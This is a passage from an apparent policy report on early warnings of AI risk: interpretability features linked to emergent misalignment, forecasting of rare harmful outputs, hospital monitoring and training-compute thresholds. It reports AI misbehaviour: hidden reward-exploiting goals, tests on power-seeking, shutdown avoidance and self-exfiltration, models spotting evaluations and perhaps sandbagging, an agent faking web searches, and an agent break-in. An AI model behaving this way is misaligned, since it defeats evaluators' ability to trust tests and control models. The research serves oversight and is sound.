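Interpretability is more useful here when researchers compare whole models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features. Then they measured each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning the model on bad code or bad advice. Finally, they raised and lowered the activity of the features that had increased the most, to see which ones changed the model's behaviour.

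Researchers named the most influential feature the "toxic persona" because it was usually active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Raising its activity in ordinary GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and lowering it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer. Among the models compared, the increase in the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

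The feature also gave a signal at a lower share of bad data than the behavioural test did. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in the training data while keeping its size fixed. Activation of the toxic-persona feature rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, but misaligned answers did not appear in the test until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

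The rise in the feature at 5% could be a false alarm, since those models passed the test, or the feature may have picked up misalignment that the test missed. Dubiński and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation: models trained on a mixture with 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked for Python formatting. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two teams used different training mixtures.

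Wang and colleagues could distinguish the models by the feature's activity on a single prompt. One output can therefore provide evidence about the whole model, but only if the observer has the earlier version for comparison and knows which of 2.1 million features to examine. The researchers knew this because they started with a behaviour that Betley's team had already found. When they ranked the features without using the misalignment questions, the toxic persona still came in the top 100, but someone would have had to read through the list and recognise the danger.

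"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" acknowledges that its experiment was a fairly easy case. The bad behaviour was common and the fine-tuning was brief, so the change inside the model stood out. A developer's full post-training changes much more, and an unfamiliar problem might not have such a clear feature. The experiment also doesn't establish how often the toxic-persona feature would rise during ordinary commercial fine-tuning, which is the false-alarm rate a regulator would need.

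Lindsey and colleagues found a similarly general signal in a model that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden goal. The goal was to please the system that scores answers during training by exploiting its known biases. A feature for those biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, whatever the subject. When they removed the conversation format from the same text, the feature was active in only one of the 100. Here too, Lindsey and colleagues knew about the goal before they looked for it.

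### Forecasting an ability from inside a training run

All of these comparisons examine a model that already has the unwanted behaviour. Developmental interpretability studies how a model's internal mechanisms form during training. If one mechanism has to form before another, detecting the first might give early warning of the second.

The best-studied case is the induction head, a mechanism for continuing a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Okonkwo" and "Mrs" later appears again, a model with an induction head will give "Okonkwo" a high probability as the next word, even if the name never appeared in training. This takes two attention heads. A previous-token head first attaches to each word a record of the word before it, so "Okonkwo" carries the record "came after Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head looks for a word with that record and copies it. The previous-token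 head is a precursor of the induction head because the induction head relies on these records.

Induction heads form abruptly, which fits the jumps that Baherwani and colleagues saw on repeated sequences. Kendiukhov describes an earlier study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer changed suddenly after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, just as these heads formed.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether the precursor could predict when the ability would appear. The single-author study used one consumer graphics card. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, with the same settings but different random starts. The ability counted as present once repetition improved a model's predictions by 2 nats, making the correct next token about seven times as likely. The models took between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps (parameter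 updates) to reach this point.

An alarm went off when a score for the previous-token head passed a fixed threshold. In all 30 runs, this happened before the ability appeared, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The runs set off the alarm in almost the same order as they developed the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

Howe compared this with an alarm based on the training loss. Although Howe chose the loss threshold in hindsight to favor that alarm, its median lead was only 50 steps. Its rank correlation was also 0.977, which shows why correlation is a poor way to judge a warning signal. An alarm that went off only when the event happened would still rank events correctly by time, but it would give no warning.

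Howe measured false alarms by training 15 models that could not gain the ability. Ten were trained on a version of the language without repetition, so they had nothing to learn it from, and five had only one layer, which is too few to build an induction head. The alarm did not go off for any of them. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and applied it to two sets of ten new runs. The first set used a wider model and sparser repetition, and the second used a different artificial language. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs of the first set and nine of the second.

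Howe then tested the alarm on a language designed to cause false alarms. In the earlier languages, each token depended only on the one before it, so a previous-token head was useful only for spotting repetition. In the new language, each token depended on the previous two. This made a previous-token head useful even without repetition, and models formed one whether or not they could go on to gain the ability. The alarm went off in all ten runs where the ability could not form.

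This was fixed by a combined signal, which required a high previous-token score and a slight improvement in copying at the same check. In the trap language, it gave no false alarms in ten blocked runs, and in the runs where the ability formed, it gave warning a median of 1,900 steps ahead. Neither measure was reliable alone, since the slight improvement in copying also gave false alarms in two of ten runs.

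Howe reports that the correct signal raised no false alarms in a total of 33 blocked runs. This is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. At that rate, most alarms could be false if dangerous models are rare.

The lead time between the alarm and the ability also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, more than doubled it. But the alarm came at a roughly constant proportion of the way to the ability, typically 84% across 80 runs. A forecast based on this proportion was right in all five runs of a further test. Howe has no explanation yet for the figure.

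### What would have to change for the largest models

Howe's method needs a known precursor, meaning a mechanism that reliably forms before the ability does. Researchers have studied induction heads for years, but nobody has identified a precursor for most dangerous abilities, such as hacking. A signal that worked without one would be far more valuable to a regulator. Howe tried such a signal, a general measure of the network's internal structure, on small networks that first memorise their training examples and only much later learn the underlying rule. It initially seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a follow-up test with criteria set in advance, it gave false alarms, and it turned out to be responding mostly to changes Howe had made to the training.

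A second obstacle is the lack of comparison runs. Howe could train dozens of models, including ones that would never gain the ability, but a developer trains its largest model only once. The developer could train small models without the data that a dangerous ability needs, and use them to estimate the rate of false alarms. Howe thinks a library of these blocked runs is the most practical idea for large developers to take from the study. It is unknown whether an alarm calibrated on small models would work on a large one, and Howe's results suggest that the alarm should be rechecked after any change that affects how quickly abilities form.

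There is some evidence from models that Howe did not train. In three families of public models with up to about a billion parameters, the precursor came before the ability. In OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI, the precursor was present after 1 billion tokens of training, when the ability was still absent. The ability had appeared by a snapshot at 21 billion tokens. But the public snapshots are too far apart, and the runs too few, to test forecasts for individual runs.

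If the 84% figure held for a large model that gained some ability after 60 days of pretraining, the alarm would sound around day 51. Nine days would be enough for the developer to pause and run more tests. An outside regulator would learn of the alarm only if the developer had chosen the right signal, recorded it throughout training and passed it on.

### Monitoring abilities instead of tasks in hospitals

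A hospital has no access to a model's training and usually can't see inside it, but it can see the mistakes the model makes at work. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for hospitals to pool this evidence. Older medical AI systems each did one job, such as predicting sepsis, and hospitals monitored each system separately because they expected its performance to get worse as patients changed. A foundation model may do hundreds of jobs with the same few abilities, so the paper recommends that hospitals monitor the abilities. It lists eight broad groups, including summarisation, translation and answering clinical questions.

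An imaginary hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from recorded appointments and write discharge instructions. In each task, the model occasionally leaves out important information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital pools the errors from all three tasks, it finds that they happen when the input is too long. It can then shorten the inputs for every task.

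Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the three tasks normally has 10 such errors a month, and in one month each has 15. Chance alone would produce at least 15 errors in a given task about one month in 12, so no single team would have much reason to worry. But it would produce at least 45 errors across the three tasks only about one month in 160, so pooling the counts makes the increase easier to detect. Pooling works this well only if the same cause raises errors in all three tasks. If only one task had a problem, the normal errors from the other two would make it harder to see.

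Hospitals could also share their results, so that a fault found in one would prompt checks in others. This would give a health regulator a signal that does not depend on the developer's cooperation. The warning would come after the first errors but perhaps before a serious injury. The false-alarm rate would depend on thresholds that nobody has set yet, and the proposal includes no trial in a real hospital.

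Kellogg and colleagues would still monitor the riskiest uses individually, such as recommending treatment without a doctor's review. They also expect automated measures to lag behind new abilities, and suggest that hospitals assign staff to watch for these abilities. Until someone notices a new ability and adds it to the list, its errors would be scattered among the existing categories or go unrecorded.

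## Forecasting rare harmful behaviour from small tests

Before release, a developer has only test results, which are weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a model safely answers all 10,000 queries drawn at random from the kind it will receive. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 3 in 10,000. The test therefore rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. But a model that fails 3 times in 10,000 would still fail about 300,000 times in a billion queries.

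If a model passes $N$ tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/N$. Ruling out a rate above one failure per billion queries at that confidence level would take about 3 billion tests without a failure.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., February 2025) proposed a way to predict rare failures from a small test. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, measured how close each test query came to causing a failure, then extrapolated from the queries that came closest.

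### From close calls to a forecast

A language model picks each token partly at random, so it may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. An ordinary test takes one answer per query and records a pass or a fail. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, the probability that an answer to it will show the behaviour being tested for. Two models might both pass a 1,000-query test even though the riskiest query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer from one model and a one-in-a-hundred chance from the other.

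Small probabilities of this kind are common, at least in small open models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five such models, without any tricks to get round their safety training. When the researchers took only the most likely answer, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. It responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests when they took 10,000 answers to each.

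Much of the danger often comes from the few queries most likely to elicit harmful behaviour, and a larger batch will usually include a riskier query than a smaller one. A million queries will include about one from the riskiest millionth, which a test of 1,000 would almost certainly miss. Jones and colleagues estimate how risky that query would be from how the highest probabilities of eliciting the behaviour grow within the test.

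They first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and can take any value, which makes it easier to extrapolate than a probability. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, shows that the largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel, in which high scores thin out along a straight line:

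$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Here $a$ is the slope, which is negative, and $b$ is a constant. The researchers fit both to the ten highest scores in the test. Now let $Q_\psi(n)$ be the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. At that score $S = 1/n$, so

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

In the paper, $b$ has the wrong sign in this last equation. Inverting the first formula turns the score back into a probability, $Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$. This is roughly the highest elicitation probability to expect among $n$ queries.

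In the invented example below, a test of 1,000 queries supplies the first two rows, and the straight line supplies the rest.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in queries cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4 to about 2.7 and so on. Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly reveal no failures. But the forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the value in the second row had been 1 in 50,000, the forecast for a million queries would have been 1 in 180 instead of 1 in 15.

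The same line can predict the share of queries whose elicitation probability will exceed some threshold. It can also predict the chance of at least one harmful answer when every query gets a single answer. That chance can be high even if no query is very risky. For example, 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer will produce at least one about 63% of the time.

### How large the errors were

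Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour, the first of which was misuse. They chose ten questions about dangerous chemicals and nine about dangerous biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that lacked the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries. They then measured how likely each query was to draw harmful information from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, which had not had post-training.

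The second was misaligned action. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions businesses use to set up a model for a particular job, for fields such as sales and medicine. Under each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid being switched off, or move its own parameters or other important information elsewhere.

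In both cases, the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the results for a much larger set, then compared the forecast with the measured results. They also tried a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, so ordinary queries influence the forecast as much as the riskiest ones. In the table, a tenfold error means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The averages are geometric, which limits the effect of a few huge errors.

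| What they forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Misaligned action: highest elicitation probability | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Misaligned action: share of queries above a threshold | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

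The 47-fold average error reflects some very large misses, since 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The 1.1-fold error makes the forecasts look too accurate, because it includes questions on which some test prompts had already made the model favour the misaligned option. On questions where none had, the average error was about 1.5-fold, compared with 1.9-fold for the baseline.

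The extreme-value method underestimated the highest misuse probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. It therefore leans towards false alarms, which are safer for a regulator than missed risks. In a related experiment, Jones and colleagues noticed that the overestimate grew as they forecast further ahead.

For most of the misuse results, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query and counted those that contained a key term. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when assuming that the highest probability in the test would stay the same. When the highest probability started below 50% and later rose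 above it, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. The researchers do not report a false-alarm rate for these predictions.

These forecasts extended to at most about a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to stay straight, since a billion queries is only a little further along a logarithmic scale, but checking this directly would be too expensive. A small bend in the line would cause a much larger error over that range.

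The method measures lead time in queries, so the number of days depends on traffic. Suppose a forecast shows the risk becoming unacceptable after 100,000 relevant queries. A product that receives 10,000 such queries a day would reach that point in ten days, and one that receives a million would reach it in less than three hours. For a popular chatbot, the forecast is therefore useful mainly before release. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could also keep updating the forecast during use to estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk.

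### Whether test queries resemble real ones

Jones and colleagues drew the small test and the larger set from the same source, so the two differed only in size. In real use, attackers switch approaches when one fails, and people find new uses for a model once they learn what it can do.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rephrasing. A forecast based only on the original wordings could be far too low.

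One solution is to test a new model on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts the replies that show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

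When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, while OpenAI's older tests, which used deliberately difficult prompts, were right 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. It was better than that assumption for most rates that changed substantially, which are the ones a warning system needs to catch.

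Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, a 21-fold difference and their largest error. They traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real software around the model, and less to changes in what users asked.

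A simulation of this kind doesn't extrapolate, so it is likely to miss very rare failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. In principle, a developer could apply the extreme-value method to real conversations, using realistic queries to estimate the rates of rarer failures, but this would require many answers to each query.

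### Behaviour that nobody has named

Elicitation probabilities, like partial-credit scores, help only with behaviour that someone has already thought to test for. Jones and colleagues chose their 19 questions about dangerous substances in advance.

The browser habit shows how this could go wrong, because nobody was tracking it when it first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated search for unfamiliar misbehaviour on a simulation of that release and found that the search would have caught the habit beforehand. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, which they already knew about when they ran the search. A tester could use such a search to find new behaviours and then forecast how often they would occur at a larger scale. But the search must first find at least one example, which is least likely for the rarest behaviours.

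Some problems appear only when a model is used for real work. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused the internal deployment of a model built to work for long periods, after incidents in which the model misbehaved. The company then turned these failures into new tests.

### Models that recognise tests

A forecast also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests, and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests. This ability makes test results harder to trust, although a model that can recognise a test will not necessarily behave differently in it.

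In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to obstacles such as warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its score if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong.

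Tests can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The comparison covered only six models from one company, and its test cases only approximately matched real ones, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Anthropic is worried about tests making models look safer than they are. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company warns in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and could deliberately underperform on them.

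The problem of models recognising tests is likely to grow. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at spotting artificial details, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may seem artificial to the next. Simulations based on real conversations are harder to recognise. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, the rate at which models showed signs of recognising a test in simulations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. But when a model uses tools, the simulation has to invent the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in these can reveal that it is a test.

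If a model is less likely to misbehave when it recognises a test, all the measured probabilities will be too low and the line fitted to them will start in the wrong place, even with more test queries.

### What a regulator would have to request

A regulator would need a random sample of recent user queries, with personal details removed, to run such a forecast itself. Developers hold this data and rarely share it. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains conversations that users of older ChatGPT models agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check on a chatbot, but nobody has shown that the approach would work for models that carry out long tasks with tools.

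The regulator would also need the version of the model that the developer plans to release, with its system prompt, tools and safety filters. A forecast for the model without these could be too high or too low. The regulator would also need the expected number of queries, ideally broken down by product, since a forecast for a million queries is of little use if the model will receive a billion.

Measuring the elicitation probabilities requires either the probabilities the model assigns to its words or a very large number of answers. A tester would need about 100,000 answers to observe ten harmful ones from a query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and about 100 million answers to do the same for 1,000 such queries. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by stopping early on queries that look unlikely to be among the riskiest.

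Angell and colleagues developed a way to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers from fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also uses a judgement of the whole answer instead of the fixed sentence that Jones and colleagues used. But it requires access to the model's parameters, which developers of the leading closed models keep private.

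*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that needs no access to the model's internals and also identifies which kinds of prompt carry the most risk. This would suit an outside regulator better. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates for individual rare events, which the method of Jones and colleagues could use as inputs. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) presents a way to train AI agents so that a small test gives a better forecast of their worst cases.

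Whatever the method, the regulator would need to know how often the grader makes mistakes, because wrong flags can easily outnumber correct ones when the behaviour is rare. If the behaviour occurs in 1 of every 100,000 answers, a grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would produce about ten false cases for every real one. People would have to check the flagged answers, or the forecast would mostly reflect the grader's mistakes.

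Finally, the regulator should ask the developer for the rates it observes after release, measured in the same way as before release, perhaps under existing duties to monitor products on the market. Williams and colleagues found the 21-fold error by making this comparison for OpenAI's models. With a record of past forecasts and outcomes, the regulator could judge how far to trust the next forecast and calculate the false-alarm rate, which is still unknown.

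## Training-compute thresholds as a signal for closer scrutiny

Running tests like these on every new model would take more experts and computing power than any regulator has, so lawmakers need a simple way to choose which models to examine. The European Union and California both use training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets the threshold at $10^{26}$. Developers with models above these thresholds have extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. In the EU, a developer can contest this presumption by arguing that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate a model that falls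 below the threshold.

A developer has to reserve chips before it starts training, so it knows roughly how much compute a model will use and could tell a regulator months before release. Checking the figure takes very little work compared with testing the model.

Training compute was also once a good indicator of capability. In 2024, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, noted that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had roughly similar abilities, and their developers had used similar amounts of compute.

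### Estimating a model's compute

A regulator can estimate the compute used in pretraining from two numbers:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model trains on. To process a token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these $N$ includes only the active ones.

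Suppose a model has 400 billion active parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4\times10^{11}) \times (2\times10^{13}) = 4.8\times10^{25}$$

This is nearly five times the EU's threshold but less than half of California's. If pretraining took 90 days at a steady pace, the model would cross the EU's threshold on day 19. Someone who knew only the total number of parameters, say 2 trillion, would get $2.4\times10^{26}$ from the formula, which is above both thresholds. Both laws also count compute used in post-training, which the developer has to add separately.

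Companies rarely publish either number for their best models, but outsiders can sometimes estimate training compute from the chips used. Leaked data suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 can do at most about $3.1\times10^{14}$ operations a second in the number format commonly used at the time. If the chips averaged a third of that speed, the run took about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP. That fraction is a guess, but anything between a quarter and a half would put GPT-4 above the EU's threshold.

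### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding better model designs, data and training methods, so they need less compute to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put this gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If a capability first needs $C_0$ operations, then after $t$ years it needs

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{6^t}$$

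If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a capability that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP would need about $1.7\times10^{25}$ after one year and $2.8\times10^{24}$ after two. It would fall below the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP after about 15 months. The same drop would take 25 months if efficiency improved threefold a year and 12 months if it improved tenfold.

As the technology spreads and chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to train a model above any fixed compute threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have warned that the $10^{25}$ threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. An agency with the staff to examine 20 models a year would need 15 years to examine 300, most of which would be well behind the leading models.

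Raising the threshold would reduce that workload, but it would also let through more models with abilities that used to require a huge training run. To keep covering the same capability for a year, the EU would have to lower its threshold from $10^{25}$ to $1.7\times10^{24}$, which would add still more models to the list. Whether to raise or lower it depends on what the regulator is looking for. Abilities that nobody has seen before are most likely to appear in the most capable models, which favours a high threshold that rises over time. Once a dangerous ability is known, smaller models will gain it too, so tracking its spread requires a threshold that falls.

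### Leading models below California's line

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used under $10^{26}$ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

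Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. California's threshold alone would therefore miss some of the models that most need scrutiny. The statement covers only "most" models, though, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than $10^{26}$ operations.

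Nesov had guessed that Anthropic used about $3\times10^{26}$ FLOP for the initial training of its Opus 4 models, but now thinks that several Opus models were below $10^{26}$. A regulator relying on the earlier guess would have wrongly placed those models above California's threshold. Developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, as McCandlish acknowledged in remarks reported by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

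McCandlish also said that relying on $10^{26}$ alone had left a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic had described that figure as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended $10^{25}$. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, but it also shows a weakness of any compute threshold, which is more likely to miss the more efficiently trained of two equally capable models.

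### Same compute, different abilities

Models with the same pretraining compute can end up with very different abilities, depending on what developers do after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 7,000 versions of language models from 2022 to 2026, most of them open models that other developers had adapted. For each of six benchmarks, it estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given level of pretraining compute.

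At $10^{24}$ FLOP, the ceiling was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard maths problems. Models fresh from pretraining already scored close to the ceiling on a test of broad knowledge, but they scored far below it on the maths and instruction tests, so a regulator who knew only their pretraining compute could not tell how good they would become.

Zhang and colleagues then fitted the ceilings to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the benchmarks, the share of newer models above the predicted ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2%. On maths, the ceiling kept rising as developers got better results from the same pretraining compute. Hacking is probably more like maths than like recalling facts, since hacking and maths both require many steps of reasoning. If so, a threshold based on last year's models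 will understate what this year's models can do. However, the evidence comes mainly from models well below the legal thresholds, and post-training may improve the largest models by more or less than it improves these.

More compute is no longer a reliable sign of a better OpenAI model. Each main GPT release used to need roughly 100 times as much compute as the last, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed $10^{27}$ FLOP. But OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by Transformer. Researchers had found ways to improve performance with less compute, and a $10^{27}$ FLOP run would have occupied around half of the company's chips for three months.

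### The case for keeping a threshold

Supporters of compute thresholds use them to decide which models to test, and do not claim that compute measures danger. Transformer's 2024 article proposes that regulators test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities but restrict a model only if the tests find any. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would go through one round of tests before selling it. If a whole generation of models proves safe, regulators can raise the threshold for the next.

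The article also argues that the obvious alternatives are worse. Testing every model directly would be a heavy burden for startups, and regulators would spend most of their time on models unlikely to be dangerous. The number of users is less closely related to capability than compute is, and it isn't known until after release. The article considers it very unlikely that a developer would hide a large training run, because the company would have to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in a secret that would probably come out.

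Bommasani and colleagues likewise concluded that thresholds are often imperfect but necessary. They advised policymakers to plan for updating the thresholds and, if needed, replacing compute with a different measure.

Data collected by Zhang and colleagues also give this position some statistical support. Base models with more compute often scored lower than smaller ones, but the ceiling after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. Taking compute into account reduced the error in predicting later ceilings by about a fifth, compared with assuming one ceiling for all models. Compute therefore helps predict what a model could become, though the improvement is modest.

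The two-stage system handles false alarms well, since the tests can clear a harmless model, but it does much less about misses. A dangerous model below the compute threshold never reaches testing, so the regulator may not learn of the mistake until someone gets hurt. The 2024 argument depended on new dangers appearing first in models trained with record amounts of compute, which is harder to believe now that Anthropic has advanced the frontier with less than $10^{26}$ operations.

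A regulator could check whether a compute threshold misses dangerous models by testing a random sample of models below it. If 30 such models all proved harmless, the regulator could be 95% confident, by the $3/N$ rule, that fewer than about 10% of models below the threshold are dangerous. A larger sample would lower this limit, though the tests could still miss some dangers.

### Pretraining loss as a substitute

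In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss. Companies would agree on common limits and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it also falls when developers find better pretraining methods.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on internal code kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A regulator counting only training operations would miss any part of this acceleration that came from better methods. However, part of the acceleration could be an artefact,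 a possibility that the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes to the researcher Toby Ord. Thezvi doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits the test set was small.

Loss also measures a model only up to the end of pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

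| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable model. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly the same loss, but their scores are 130, 133 and 140.

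Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. Flawed reward signals can teach a model to chase scores or pursue unintended goals, so the limit could make that risk worse. Different companies' losses are also not on the same scale. A common set of test text would help, but each company would have to keep it out of its training data.

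### Capability scores and the size of the developer

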